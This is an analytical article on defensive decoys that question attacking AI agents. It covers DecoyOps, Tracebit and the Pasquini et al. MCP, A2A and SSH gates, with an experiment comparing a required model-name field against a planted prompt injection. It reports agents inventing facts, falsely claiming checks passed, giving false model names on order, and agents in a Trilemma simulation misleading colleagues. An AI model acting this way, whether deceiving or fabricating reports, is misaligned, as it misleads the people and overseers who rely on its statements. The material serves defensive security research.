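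Opening the file sets off the first alert, whether the visitor is a person, a scanner or an agent. An instruction in the text leads a model to look up a particular domain name, which sets off the second alert. DecoyOps treats that lookup as a sign that a model has read the file and acted on it. Further instructions tell the agent to contact a DecoyOps address and report its task, tools, underlying model and workspace.

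DecoyOps puts its questions in the decoy file, so they can reach an agent that reads the file somewhere else. An intruder may copy a file of fake credentials and give it to an agent on another computer, and that agent could still respond if the computer has internet access. Agent Provocateur, by contrast, can question only visitors that connect to it. However, DecoyOps's method is a form of prompt injection, because it relies on the agent obeying instructions in a file that is supposed to contain something else.

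The second signal is also weaker evidence of a language model than DecoyOps suggests, because some programs automatically look up every domain name they find in a file.

DecoyOps also runs a fake MCP server, which agents find through a bait configuration file. The server records each tool call in full, then returns a believable fake result. In the company's example, an agent calls a tool named "get_credential" with "aws" as the service and "prod" as the environment. These fields take the place of a written question, because the agent has to fill them in with what it wants, in this case a credential for live AWS systems.

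DecoyOps claims more than 2,700 incidents and 860 attackers from a single deployment. A console display on its site labels 350 of the events, about 13 percent, as AI. Palisade found about one potential agent per million attempts. Palisade's figure includes every attempt by every script, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about what DecoyOps calls AI.

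DecoyOps's featured example adds to those doubts. Five machines targeted a fake "credential vault", with about half a second between their first requests, and DecoyOps classified them as an AI agent that had "beaconed back". The site doesn't show what the agent reported. Instead, DecoyOps emphasizes the speed of the requests and the machines' bad reputations, which are just as typical of ordinary attack scripts. The seller's figures are undated, and no outside check of them has been published. DecoyOps also claims that every other platform only detects that someone opened the bait, which overlooks Agent Provocateur and Palisade's 2024 honeypot.

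### Tracebit's Grandstanding

Tracebit's October 2026 study includes a technique called Grandstanding, meant to persuade an attacking agent to disclose its access and intentions. It is one of nine "Context Bombs", Tracebit's name for traps that influence an agent through the documents and services it discovers. Most of the others are designed to waste the agent's time or steer it away from real targets.

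Asking about access suits AWS, the cloud environment where Tracebit ran the test. On an office network, a defender wants to know which machine an intruder controls, but in AWS an intruder's reach depends largely on which identities it holds and what each is allowed to do. An agent that disclosed its access could therefore show the defender which credentials to revoke.

Tracebit tested seven models. It gave each agent an AWS identity with few permissions, the same investigation task and two hours to work. It tested each of the nine techniques alone, then all nine together, and compared the results with runs that had only standard canaries. Each model had roughly ten runs per condition, so about 70 of the study's 773 runs tested Grandstanding.

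None of the study's headline findings is about Grandstanding alone. The largest effects come from runs that used all nine techniques, so they can't show how much Grandstanding contributed. The measures also don't suit a technique meant to extract information. Tracebit compared how many objectives the agents completed, how quickly they reached the first one, how long they ran, what the models cost and how often the agents targeted canaries. If an agent described its access and plans in full and then completed its attack without delay, Grandstanding would appear to have had no effect. A better measure would be how many agents disclosed something and how much of it was true. Tracebit chose each agent's starting identity and task, so it could check those parts of any disclosure against its own records.

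## Does a plain question work better than a hidden instruction?

A defender who wants to know which model is behind an attack can ask openly, as Agent Provocateur does, or plant an instruction for the model to obey, as DecoyOps and Palisade's 2024 honeypot do. Pasquini and colleagues compared the two approaches in November 2026. They asked openly with a declarative gate, a step in a decoy service where callers must state which model or harness they are using before they can continue. A caller who completes all the steps receives fake credentials.

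### A required field in an MCP handshake

The MCP decoy poses as a server that holds credentials for updating the software at a group of electricity substations. In the version of MCP it imitates, the client opens a connection with a handshake, giving its name and the optional features it supports. One of these features, sampling, lets the server send prompts for the client to run through its own model and return the resulting text. The decoy makes sampling compulsory and adds a field for the name of the model that will handle the prompts. If the field is missing, the decoy refuses the connection and returns an error that lists the requirements.

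In one recorded attack, an agent running Mistral Medium 3.5 in a harness called OpenClaw sent an empty request. The error message listed the missing fields and asked for the model's full name as its provider writes it. Two seconds later, the agent sent a complete request with its true model name. It also gave its client name as "openclaw-agent", which revealed the harness.

The extra field departs slightly from the real protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), a client declares only that it supports sampling, and later includes the model's name with the text it sends back. A real server that used sampling would therefore receive the name anyway, but the decoy requires it before opening a session.

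An agent that knows the specification well could notice the difference, and the disguise is also becoming outdated. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated sampling on 28 July 2026, so new servers shouldn't use it. Under the current rules, clients send their details with every request, and servers can't rely on an earlier handshake. But sampling stays in the specification for at least another year, and an out-of-date server wouldn't be unusual on a company network.

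After the handshake, the agent must write three short documents before it gets the credentials. These are behavioural gates, which identify a model from how it writes.

### The A2A and SSH services

The A2A decoy poses as a change desk, the office that approves changes to live systems. Its agent card requires every message to name the model that wrote it and the harness that sent it. The visiting agent then files a change request one section at a time, including a plan, a notice to the control room and a procedure for undoing the change. Approval unlocks the credentials or lets the agent send commands to the site's equipment.

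The SSH decoy imitates a server that runs a company's automated jobs, with keys, passwords and operating instructions for an intruder to find. At first, some of its commands don't run and instead display a request for the caller to run a program called node-access and enter the model handling the task and the harness that model runs in.

The SSH request looks the least natural of the three. MCP and A2A exist to connect AI software, but SSH is decades older than language models and doesn't need information about them. In the main evaluation, which covered 15 models, agents gave some name, true or false, in 99 percent of runs against the MCP service, 95 percent against A2A and 87 percent against SSH. That order is consistent with agents answering natural-looking requests more readily, but the services differ in other ways too. For example, an agent has to log in to the SSH server before it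 sees the request.

### Getting a usable answer

Some models tended to fill the field with placeholders or invented names. Pasquini and colleagues got better answers by requiring a set format, such as two or three lowercase segments joined by slashes, with a letter and a digit in the last one. This format automatically rules out two common false answers, a single letter and the word "claude" alone. The decoy can describe the format but should never show a valid example, because agents copy the example almost every time.

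The decoys also reject names from a list of placeholders and retired models that agents often give instead of their own. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 in Hermes Agent named six older models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The MCP decoy rejected each one and described the field again, and the agent named its actual model on the seventh attempt.

The last technique is to reject early attempts regardless of their content. The SSH decoy rejects the first two complete declarations on every connection and accepts the third. Each retry gives the defender another answer to compare, and agents differ in how they react to the error. The A2A decoy adds a bluff for obviously false names, with an error message hinting that the name doesn't match the caller's writing style.

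Pasquini and colleagues present these techniques as lessons from building the decoys and don't measure how much each one adds. They also tuned the services with an automated process in which Claude Opus 5 designed a service and several models attacked it. Each attacker then received questions, written as if from its operator, about whether it had suspected a honeypot and why it had acted as it did. Another agent revised the service using the answers and the recorded attacks.

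### Sixty attacks on four versions

To compare the gate with a prompt injection, Pasquini and colleagues built four versions of the MCP service.

| Version | How it asks for the model's name | What happens if the agent gives no name |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Required field in the handshake | The server refuses the connection |
| No request | Doesn't ask, but has an address that records anything sent to it | Nothing |
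| Injection | Planted message tells the agent to send its model and harness to that address | Nothing |
| Injection with a false name | The same message, addressed to a model called Mixtral | Nothing |

The planted message was the Important Message, which Palisade had also adapted for its honeypot, with only the task changed. The new task was to report the model's identity "so the client registry stays current". The agent saw the message in the instructions the server sends on connection and again in the description of the server's tool.

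Five models took part. Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code, while GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran in Hermes Agent. Each model attacked every version three times, for 60 runs in total. They were told to gain access to the server, by getting a command line, working credentials or a logged-in session, and to check that the access worked.

The gate obtained the true model name in 14 of its 15 runs, at least once from each of the five models. The two injection versions obtained it in none of their 30 runs. The agents did send 27 messages to the address in the injection, but these were empty or contained a placeholder such as "test-model" or, in the last version, the name Mixtral.

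Pasquini and colleagues also read the agents' reasoning during the attacks and interviewed them afterwards, to see whether the request for a name had made them suspicious. For this part they excluded 20 of the 60 runs, because the agents had looked up the server's network name, which contained the word "trap". This left nine gate runs and 21 injection runs.

In all 21 injection runs, the agent identified the planted text as a prompt injection during the attack. In 12 of them, it then called the machine a honeypot or trap because of that text. In the interviews, 16 of the 21 agents cited the injection as a reason to think the machine was a decoy or to be unsure whether it was. None of the nine agents that encountered the gate treated the model field as hostile during the attack, though two mentioned it afterwards. The interviews are weaker evidence than the reasoning during the attack, because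 an agent asked about honeypots may look back for signs of one.

The agents that recognized the injection kept attacking, so the defender could still watch them. But they also reported it to their operators. One agent wrote in its final report that the address "is designed to harvest AI-agent fingerprints" and suggested flagging it as a trap. This may not matter much for a canary, since the alert has already gone out by then. But it is a serious problem for a honeypot meant to study attackers for months, because an operator can use one report to warn every agent they send later.

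The excluded runs are weak evidence that suspicion of the machine doesn't always stop an agent from answering. Six of them were gate runs, and the gate failed only once in all 15, so at least five of those six agents named their model on a server whose name contained "trap". Some may have done so before they looked up the server's name.

### How far the result reaches

The gap between the gate's 14 of 15 and the injection's 0 of 30 is too large to be explained by chance. If the runs are independent, then at 95 percent confidence the gate's true success rate could be as low as 72 percent and the injection's as high as about 9.5 percent. The runs aren't fully independent, because each model attacked each version three times. A more cautious comparison counts models instead of runs. The gate did better with all five models, which would happen one time in 32 if each method were equally likely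 to do better with any given model.

The finding about suspicion is less certain. None of the nine agents objected to the gate during the attack, but that is consistent with a true objection rate of up to 28 percent. The five models also come from only three developers, and Claude Opus 5 was the only proprietary model. Pasquini and colleagues explain that most leading proprietary models refused the attack tasks, and that they had access to Claude Opus 5 through a special programme for security work.

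The experiment also tested only one injection wording, which the benchmark *AgentDojo* introduced in 2024. In that benchmark, a message with the same generic greeting made GPT-4o carry out the attacker's task in 45.8 percent of test cases. Addressing the message to the wrong model cut this to 23.7 percent. Developers have had two years to train their models against that text, and an exact copy of a published attack is about the easiest kind to recognize.

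Other injections could do better. In the AgentDojo tests, success rates varied widely with wording, and injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, succeeding up to 70 percent of the time. Pasquini and colleagues put theirs in the connection instructions and the tool description instead. They also compared an untuned injection with a gate that had gone through rounds of tuning, partly against models from the same group of 15.

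The result therefore supports only the narrow claim that a tuned gate obtained model names from these five agents and a well-known injection did not. It doesn't establish that injections in general fail against current models. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT that worked 50 percent of the time in testing. The email looked like a colleague's follow-up on a company restructuring and claimed that the assistant already had full authorization. OpenAI considers such attacks, which resemble con artists' tricks, more effective than plain orders to the model.

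### Why agents answer

Pasquini and colleagues attribute the gate's success to its fit with the agent's task. The request comes from the protocol, the agent has to answer it to continue its task, and it doesn't tell the model to do anything else. An agent trying to reach a server treats the model field as another blank to fill in, like a username. Thinkst offers a looser version of this explanation for Agent Provocateur, describing agents as "highly 'suggestible'" even without prompt injection.

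One part of this explanation doesn't fit the experiment. The gate contains no order to drop the task, but neither does the Important Message, which tells the agent to go back to its task once it has reported its identity. Leaving the goal in place therefore can't explain the difference between 14 successes and none.

A more likely explanation is that agents had to satisfy the gate to get what they wanted. An agent that ignored the injection lost nothing, and one that sent "test-model" could carry on. The gate would have rejected that answer and asked again. Agents often give the gate false names too, with at least one in about a third of runs in the main evaluation. Some of the gate's advantage may therefore come from repeating the question. An injection whose address rejected placeholders and asked again might have collected a few true names.

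The injection was also written as if it came from the agent's user, which the agents had good reason to doubt because they received it from a server they were attacking, whereas the gate's error message accurately appeared to come from the server. Pasquini and colleagues say they changed only how the service asked for the name, but the versions also differed in the apparent sender, whether the agent needed to answer and whether the service checked the answer. Separating the effects of these differences would require more versions, such as an ordinary-looking model field that the agent could leave blank, or the Important Message on a server that withheld the credentials until the agent complied. Drosera's registration notice resembles the optional field, but Trent has no figures on how many attacking agents respond to it.

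*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) offers some independent support for the idea that agents answer requests that suit the situation. In an experiment with an email assistant running on Llama 3.3, the user asked only for a summary, but a business email said an automatic reply would be fine. The assistant sent a reply in 49.8 percent of cases. When the email claimed that company policy had already authorized the reply, the figure rose only to 54.0 percent.

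In another of their tests, fixed attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, while an automated attacker that kept changing the circumstances around its request to make the action seem appropriate succeeded 96.7 percent of the time. Repeated attempts probably account for some of that difference. These assistants were also doing office work for a user, whereas the agents in the gate experiment were breaking into a server and had more reason to distrust what they read.

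### Is a gate a prompt injection?

Pasquini and colleagues accept that the boundary between their gate and prompt injection is "fuzzy and hard to trace", since prompt injection has no standard definition. They prefer to call the gate a form of adversarial reward hacking, in which the defender arranges the environment so that revealing the information becomes the agent's easiest way to reach its goal. They place no separate message in the agent's context and change its course as little as they can.

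The distinction is hard to maintain under OpenAI's definition, which covers instructions in outside content meant to make a model do something its user didn't ask for. The gate's error message is outside content that specifies what the caller must send, and no attacker asks an agent to reveal its model. But the attacker did ask the agent to get in, and that includes filling in required fields. Whether the gate counts depends on how much the attacker's original order covers, as it would for a genuine registration form.

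The gate is more clearly an injection under Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's account. Because agents meet legitimate instructions everywhere, they reject the idea that an injection is simply an instruction hidden in data. They argue that many injections work by supplying a false fact that would make the requested action appropriate if it were true. The gate does this when it presents the model's name as something MCP requires. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also classes fake access steps as injections, including one that an agent mistook for an ordinary way to reveal a page's content.

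The SSH service comes closest to giving a hidden instruction. Its commands print text telling the caller to run a program and state "the model handling the task", which could only be meant for a language model or a person running one. Pasquini and colleagues describe a gate as containing no instruction addressed to the model. That description fits the MCP field much better than the SSH service.

If the gate is an injection, its success can't show that asking avoids injection. The explanation would then be that a request works when it looks like a normal condition of the task, whatever it is called. Pasquini and colleagues come close to saying this when they expect that repeatedly improving an injection for this purpose would produce something like a gate.

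This version of the explanation also suggests why training against injections may not stop agents from answering. A model can learn to distrust a message in a server's reply that claims to come from its user. Learning to distrust required fields is harder because real services use so many of them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can block every false claim of this kind without also blocking some true ones, because the agent often can't check whether a claim is true. In this case it sometimes can, since the MCP specification is public and contains no such field. But an agent can get past the gate more easily by entering the name of another current model in the right format than by refusing to answer.

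## How far can the intruder's answers be believed?

In one of Thinkst's examples, the decoy asked an attacking agent for the fingerprint of its machine's SSH host key, and the agent supplied a key that didn't exist. If the machine had a host key, the agent could have printed the real fingerprint with a single command. Thinkst's only explanation is that agents "will sometimes make up answers out of whole cloth". Thinkst was satisfied with catching the agent, which is reasonable for an alarm. But a defender who disables accounts or disconnects machines based on an agent's answers needs to know how often those answers are true.

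The wording of an answer probably won't reveal that the agent made it up. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open-weight models on questions that lacked necessary information. The models asked for clarification in about a third of cases and otherwise guessed. Their guesses were less accurate than their answers to complete questions but sounded just as certain. An attacking agent can often look up what it doesn't know, but a form with required fields still encourages guessing.

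### Half the statements, a third of the runs

The best measurements are of how accurately agents name their own model, because whoever launches a test agent knows which model it runs on. In the main evaluation of their three decoys, Pasquini and colleagues collected 16,925 statements in which an agent named its model. The agent named the wrong model in 7,854 of them, or 46 percent.

Agents look more truthful when results are counted by run rather than by statement. They gave their true name at some point in 89 percent of runs and a false one in 32 percent. Counting by statement gives a different result because agents that start guessing tend to continue. Half of all runs contained eight statements or fewer, but one contained 123.

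| Share of runs in which | MCP | A2A | SSH | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent gave its true name at some point | 88% | 91% | 84% | 89% |
| the agent gave a false name at some point | 38% | 19% | 54% | 32% |
| the agent gave only false names | 10% | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| the agent's first answer was its true name | 69% | 80% | 81% | 76% |

The decoys cause some of the false names. In the SSH runs, 81 percent of agents gave their true name first and 54 percent gave a false name at some point, so at least 35 percent gave their true name first and a false one later. The SSH decoy always refuses the first two complete declarations, which gives even a truthful agent a reason to try a different answer.

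None of these agents was told to hide which model it was, and agents told to give a false name usually do so. The figures therefore apply to attackers who haven't thought about hiding the model.

### Why the false names are out of date

Thirteen of the 15 models falsely gave their name as a Claude 3.5 Sonnet version from October 2024. Twelve sent GPT-4o, and ten sent the letter "x". About 25 percent of all statements were placeholders, 18 percent named a retired model, and 7 percent named a developer or model family without a specific model. Only 1 percent named another model in the test. These shares add up to slightly more than 46 percent, probably because the count of 7,854 leaves out strings that agents copied from the decoy's own text.

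A language model can't inspect itself to find its name. It learns about AI models from text, most of which was written before it existed, so the names that appear most often in that text belong to older models. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that models misidentify themselves for this reason, and also because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of how to extract models' hidden instructions, found that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models which misstated their origin mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

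Agents probably use placeholders for a simpler reason. They write their first requests much as programmers do when they type "x" or "test" into a field just to see how a service responds.

It is surprising that 89 percent of runs produced the true name, given how little models seem to know about themselves. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each, directly and without a harness. The answers gave the exact model 8 percent of the time. Another 56 percent were partly right, usually naming just the developer or family, and 36 percent were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 all ten times.

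Two models that appear in both studies show how large the gap is. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself GPT-4o mini in all ten of its answers to Yan and colleagues, but correctly identified itself to the decoys in 91 percent of runs. Qwen3.8-Max answered only "Qwen" all ten times, but gave the decoys its full name in 98 percent of runs.

The agents most likely found the name in their harness, which has to specify which model to call and may put the model's name in its instructions or in a settings file. Another possible reason is that the decoys demanded a full name and rejected vague ones. Neither study tested these explanations. If the harness is the source, an attacker whose harness never mentions the model may unintentionally get the same protection as one who orders the agent to lie.

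### Taking the first valid name

When an agent gives several names, the defender has to choose one. Pasquini and colleagues take the first one that has the right format, names a language model and isn't on their list of common false answers.

Believing the first answer identifies the model in 76 percent of runs, and this rule raises the figure to 89 percent. The rule found the true name in all but one of the runs in which the agent gave it, so nearly all the remaining failures are runs in which the agent gave only false names or none. Results vary by model, from 69 percent for Hy3 to 100 percent for Grok-4.6.

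One Grok-4.6 run in Hermes Agent shows why the rule is needed. The agent first named GPT-4o. About two and a half minutes later, it tried three handshakes with no model name, and the decoy refused them. Less than a minute after that, it sent its true name for the only time, followed within 0.4 seconds by four other strings. By the end, it had sent 123 handshakes with 69 different strings in the model field. These included the names of four other Grok models, and the last one it sent was GPT-4o again.

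A model can't write four separate requests in 0.4 seconds, so the agent had presumably written a script to try a list of values. One value, "netherby/kirkbride", combined names from the decoy. This looks more like guessing a password than trying to hide.

The rule discards GPT-4o because it is on the list of false answers, skips the empty handshakes and picks Grok-4.6. Choosing the most frequent name or the last one would have failed. Choosing the last name would also have failed in the Claude Sonnet 5 run, where the agent named an older Sonnet model after the decoy had accepted the agent's true name. But the rule depends on agents trying their own name before those of other current models. If another Grok model had come first in the script, the rule would probably have picked that one.

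The list of false answers also needs regular updating, since future agents will give the names of today's models, which will be outdated by then. But an old name can be a true answer. The list includes Mistral Large 2407, which Mistral released for download, so an attacker could still be running it. The decoy would then reject a true answer and push the agent towards a false one.

### Inventions, placeholders and lies

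*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes to be true). DeepSeek-V4-Flash was wrong when it called itself GPT-4o mini, but it may not have been dishonest, because it may have learned that answer in training.

A placeholder such as "x", which the agent enters to get past a field, contains almost no information, and the decoy can reject it and ask again. An invented answer, like the SSH key, is specific and believable but has no basis. A format check won't catch it if the format is right. Asking the same question twice won't help much either, because the agent can copy its first answer from its context.

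An agent lies only if it has the right answer and gives another one to mislead. The decoy's log can't show whether this happened, because an invented username and a deliberately false one look the same. Even the Grok-4.6 run, in which the agent clearly had its true name, fits guessing better than lying.

The main difference for the defender is that checking usually exposes an invented value, because it matches nothing in the company's records. A capable liar can choose a value that matches them, such as the name of a real employee's account.

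### Which answers a defender can check

| Answer | What a defender can compare it with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MAC address | Equipment list and address records | The agent may give another machine's address |
| SSH host key fingerprint | Keys of the company's servers | The agent may give another server's key |
| Username | Account list and login records | A common name may match by chance |
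| Planned targets | Existing systems now, and the agent's later actions | The plan may change, or the defender may block it |
| Objective | Almost nothing | The agent may lie, or its operator may have misled it |

How much a match proves depends on how easily an agent could have guessed the answer. Let *h* be the share of agents that look the answer up, and *g* the chance that an invented answer matches the company's records. If answers that agents look up always match, the share of matching answers that are genuine is

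*h* / (*h* + *g*(1 − *h*)).

Suppose half the agents look up their username and the other half invent one, usually "root" or "admin". If the invented names match a real account half the time, only two thirds of the matching answers come from agents that looked. A matching SSH fingerprint is much better evidence, because the usual modern format encodes a 256-bit number and an invented one has practically no chance of matching.

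A match can still point to the wrong machine. An agent that has scanned the network may have the host keys and MAC addresses of dozens of machines in its context, and it could report one of those instead of its own. The defender should also compare the answer with the source of the connection. If the connection came from the build server and the agent gives that server's fingerprint, the two records support each other.

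A failed match proves less. The agent may have invented the answer, but it may also have reported the attacker's own computer or a real machine missing from the inventory.

A defender can check part of an answer about planned targets immediately by looking up whether the named systems exist and whether the agent has already contacted them. The defender can check the rest only by watching what the agent does next, and by then the answer may be out of date. In the DeepSeek campaign that Unit 42 uncovered, an agent asked about its plans early on could truthfully have named Langflow and still have turned to n8n later.

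Acting on the answer can also make it harder to tell whether it was true. If the defender cuts off a server the agent has named and the agent never appears there, the answer may have been false or the defence may have worked. Checking the server's logs and watching it more closely take little effort and are safer than shutting it down at once. A hostile operator could instruct an agent to name an important server in the hope that the company will take it offline.

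### The stated objective

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on how companies authorize AI agents, explains why purpose is hard to verify. A system can predict whether an agent will exceed its budget and later check the prediction. It can also estimate what the user wanted, but it can never confirm the estimate because it can't observe the user's mind. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, gives the example of an agent that declares "data analysis" as its purpose while its code scans the network and tests credentials. The design therefore limits what an agent can do instead of trusting its declaration.

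The problem is slightly less severe for an attacking agent, because its operator's instructions exist as text. But Unit 42 saw the DeepSeek agent's instructions only because they leaked, and a defender can't count on a leak during an attack.

The agent's instructions may also be misleading. In an espionage campaign described by Anthropic, the attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. If a decoy had asked Claude for its objective, Claude could have honestly answered that it was doing authorized security work. A defender who believed this might have stopped responding to the intrusion.

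No published study seems to have measured how often attacking agents state their objective truthfully. Palisade's honeypot asked visitors for a poem about their purpose, but Reworr and Volkov had no record of the visitors' real instructions to compare it with.

We can't infer from the results for model names how accurately agents report their objectives. An objective should be easier to report in one respect, because the agent has its orders in context but may not have its model's name there. But naming the model doesn't hinder the attack, while an agent that admits to stealing customer data might expect the service to refuse to help. A decoy can also reject a badly formed model name and ask again, but it has no similar way to recognize a false objective.

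In one session recorded by Pasquini and colleagues, Kimi-K3 made both true and false statements. It told an early version of the MCP decoy its true model name and called its client "netherby-recon", a fairly open reference to reconnaissance. To get the credentials, it then had to write a log entry and other records about a planned change at a substation. Within 40 seconds of opening the session, it had falsely claimed that "All pre-deployment checks passed" and that engineers had tested a database under simulated load. The agent was writing documents the decoy had requested, rather than lying in reply to a direct question, but a decoy that asks for a business reason could easily get similar fabrications.

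In the closest experiment, *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company where AI agents divided up tasks for four employees. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employee wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed her. They were instructed not to reveal private information, but another agent kept asking why they had chosen their task. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 107 misled the others. Of these, 41 made at least one false claim, and 66 offered a true fact as if it were their real reason.

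Only eight of the 41 agents made up their false claims entirely. Most started from something true, such as real past work, and drew a false conclusion from it. An attacking agent that did the same might tell a decoy it was checking backups, which would be true but incomplete. It also wasn't always clear that an agent was lying. Twenty of the 41 acknowledged in their private reasoning that the claim was false before making it, but 18 of those then talked themselves out of that doubt.

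These agents had a sympathetic secret and explicit orders to keep it, in a single invented scenario, so the rate is weak evidence of how an attacker's agent would behave. The version without confidentiality orders is closer to the case of an attacker who hasn't planned for questions. In that version, 71 percent of all agents revealed the real reason, although 59 percent also gave a false or misleading one at some point. With strong orders to keep private information secret, the share that revealed it fell to 1 percent. An attacker could add a similar order to an agent's instructions in one sentence.

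## What can a decoy learn without trusting the intruder's answers?

An attacker can order an agent to lie about its model, but the agent still has to write with that model and act through its harness. Pasquini and colleagues designed their decoys to use both the writing and the actions as evidence. They named the system Shibboleth, after the biblical story in which people gave away who they were by how they pronounced that word. Behavioural gates similarly make the agent produce something that shows its characteristic habits, whatever name it gives.

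The result identifies software, not a person. It can help a defender notice that the same model and harness recur across attacks.

### Making the agent write

Some inputs reveal much more than others. Many agents try the username "root", but two models asked to describe a planned repair will probably differ in their wording, order and choice of detail. Pasquini and colleagues express this as a gate's discriminative power, which is the average total variation distance between the inputs of two different attackers. For two attackers whose inputs follow the distributions *P* and *Q*, the distance is

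½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|,

where the sum covers every possible input *x*. It is 0 if the attackers behave identically and 1 if they never give the same input. Suppose one agent enters "root" 90 percent of the time and "admin" otherwise, while another enters "root" 70 percent of the time. The distance is 0.2. A defender who sees one username and has to choose between the two agents, both equally likely, can be right at most 60 percent of the time.

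A page of prose can bring the distance much closer to 1, so the MCP service requires three documents: an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. The service rejects texts that are under 80 characters or that the agent has already submitted. Agents can evade the ban on copies, at least partly. When Kimi-K3 asked an early version of the service for a second substation's credentials, it resubmitted its earlier texts with the new site's name, and the service accepted them.

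In another session, Kimi-K3 identified itself as Gemini 1.5 Pro, a retired Google model, so the log entry was the only useful evidence of which model was attacking.

### Matching the text to a model

The classifier keeps the text the agent composed freely and leaves out fixed protocol values and identifiers. It breaks each text into character n-grams, which here are runs of two to five characters within a word, so "log" yields "lo", "og" and "log". Each n-gram gets a weight that rises with how often it appears in the text and falls with how many other texts contain it. This standard weighting, called tf-idf, reduces the influence of letter combinations that every model uses.

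Each text is now a list of numbers, one per n-gram. The classifier averages the lists from one attack into a fingerprint, *f*. Beforehand, the defender runs each known model against the decoy a few times and averages those fingerprints into a template, *T*. The classifier also subtracts the overall average, *μ*, from both, which removes what the models have in common, and picks the model with the highest score on

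cos(*f* − *μ*, *T* − *μ*).

The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose there are three models and only three n-grams. Model A tends to write "verified", model B "checked" and model C "confirmed". The intruder has written two texts.

| | "ver" | "che" | "con" |
|---|---|---|---|
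| Template for A | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Template for B | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Template for C | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Intruder's text 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Intruder's text 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The intruder's fingerprint is the average of its two texts, (5, 3, 1). The average of the templates is (3, 3, 3). Subtracting it gives (2, 0, −2) for the intruder and (3, −2, −1) for model A. To get the cosine, the classifier multiplies the matching entries, adds the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

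(2×3 + 0×(−2) + (−2)×(−1)) / (√8 × √14) = 8 / 10.58 ≈ 0.76.

The same calculation gives 0.19 for model B and −0.94 for model C, so the classifier chooses A.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried more elaborate methods, which did no better on known models and worse on new ones. Their simpler method lets a defender add a newly released model by recording a few of its attacks, without retraining. But the classifier always picks the nearest template, so it will name the wrong model if the intruder is running one the defender has never recorded.

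### Results on unfamiliar tasks and harnesses

The main evaluation paired 15 models with three harnesses, and also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Each pairing made six attacks. Each attack used one of seven tasks chosen at random, such as collecting credentials, copying sensitive data, leaving a way back in or estimating what access to the target would be worth. Each task had five wordings.

An attacker's task and harness may be unlike any the defender has recorded. To simulate this, Pasquini and colleagues left out one task or one harness when building the templates, then tested the classifier on the attacks they had left out.

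| Service and test | Correct from writing alone | True model among the three best matches | Correct with declarations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, familiar conditions | 45% | 67% | 91% |
| MCP, new task | 36% | 54% | 91% |
| MCP, new harness | 41% | 62% | 90% |
| A2A, familiar conditions | 54% | 78% | 92% |
| A2A, new task | 54% | 76% | 92% |
| A2A, new harness | 51% | 75% | 92% |

Random guessing among 15 models would be right about 7 percent of the time, so the writing carries information about the model. Identifying the model from its writing still fails in about half of all attacks. Under familiar conditions, accuracy ranges from 81 percent for Grok-4.6 to 21 percent for GLM-5.3.

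Most of the accuracy in the last column comes from the declarations, which alone identify the model in 88 percent of MCP runs and 90 percent of A2A runs. The combined method uses the writing only when it finds no valid declaration, and this corrects roughly a quarter of the failures on MCP and a fifth on A2A. The gain is probably small partly because the request for a name comes before the writing tasks. An agent that never gets past the handshake may leave no prose to classify, and the evaluation counts such runs as failures.

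Pasquini and colleagues held back tasks and harnesses for testing but did not hold back models, and they had already tuned the decoys on the models that were hardest to identify. They give no separate accuracy figure for models added after the tuning, which a defender would need when the next generation of models comes out.

### When the attacker orders a false name

Pasquini and colleagues then tested six of the models on the A2A service, ordering them to conceal their identity and give a particular false name. They used three false names, all belonging to real models outside the group of 15. The only task was to gain access to the target. The same six models also attacked without the order.

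When ordered to give an assigned name, the agents did so in 92 percent of the runs and gave their own name in the other 8 percent. The accuracy of their declarations therefore fell from 95 to 8 percent, and the combined method also failed because it accepts any valid name as true. The classifier's accuracy on the writing fell only from 81 to 77 percent, because the order did little to change how the agents wrote.

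The small drop is more informative than the 77 percent, because the classifier started from 81 percent here, compared with 54 percent on the same service in the main evaluation. These six models don't seem unusually easy to identify, since they averaged 53 percent across services in the main evaluation. Using a single task, and mostly a single harness, may have made them easier to identify here. A defender facing unknown attackers shouldn't expect to identify three quarters of those that lie.

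Pasquini and colleagues propose accepting the model name an agent gives only if the defender has a template for that model, and otherwise identifying the model from the agent's writing. This raised accuracy from 8 to 79 percent for agents that lied, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent for the others.

The repair worked in this experiment because none of the false names had a template. An attacker can defeat it by giving the name of a popular model that the defender has almost certainly recorded, a case the experiment didn't include. The defender could check every declared name against the writing, but honest agents would often fail too, because the classifier's first choice is so frequently wrong.

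A looser check would accept the declared model if it were among the three best matches. Based on the A2A figure of 78 percent, this would wrongly flag about 22 percent of honest agents. It would catch about 84 percent of lying agents if they named one of the other 14 models at random, but fewer if the attacker chose a model with a similar style. These estimates assume that lying doesn't affect the writing. Nobody has published a test of this check.

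### Shell commands and clicks

The SSH service collects no prose, so it can identify a model only from what the agent declares. It also records every command, but Pasquini and colleagues don't yet use the commands to identify models.

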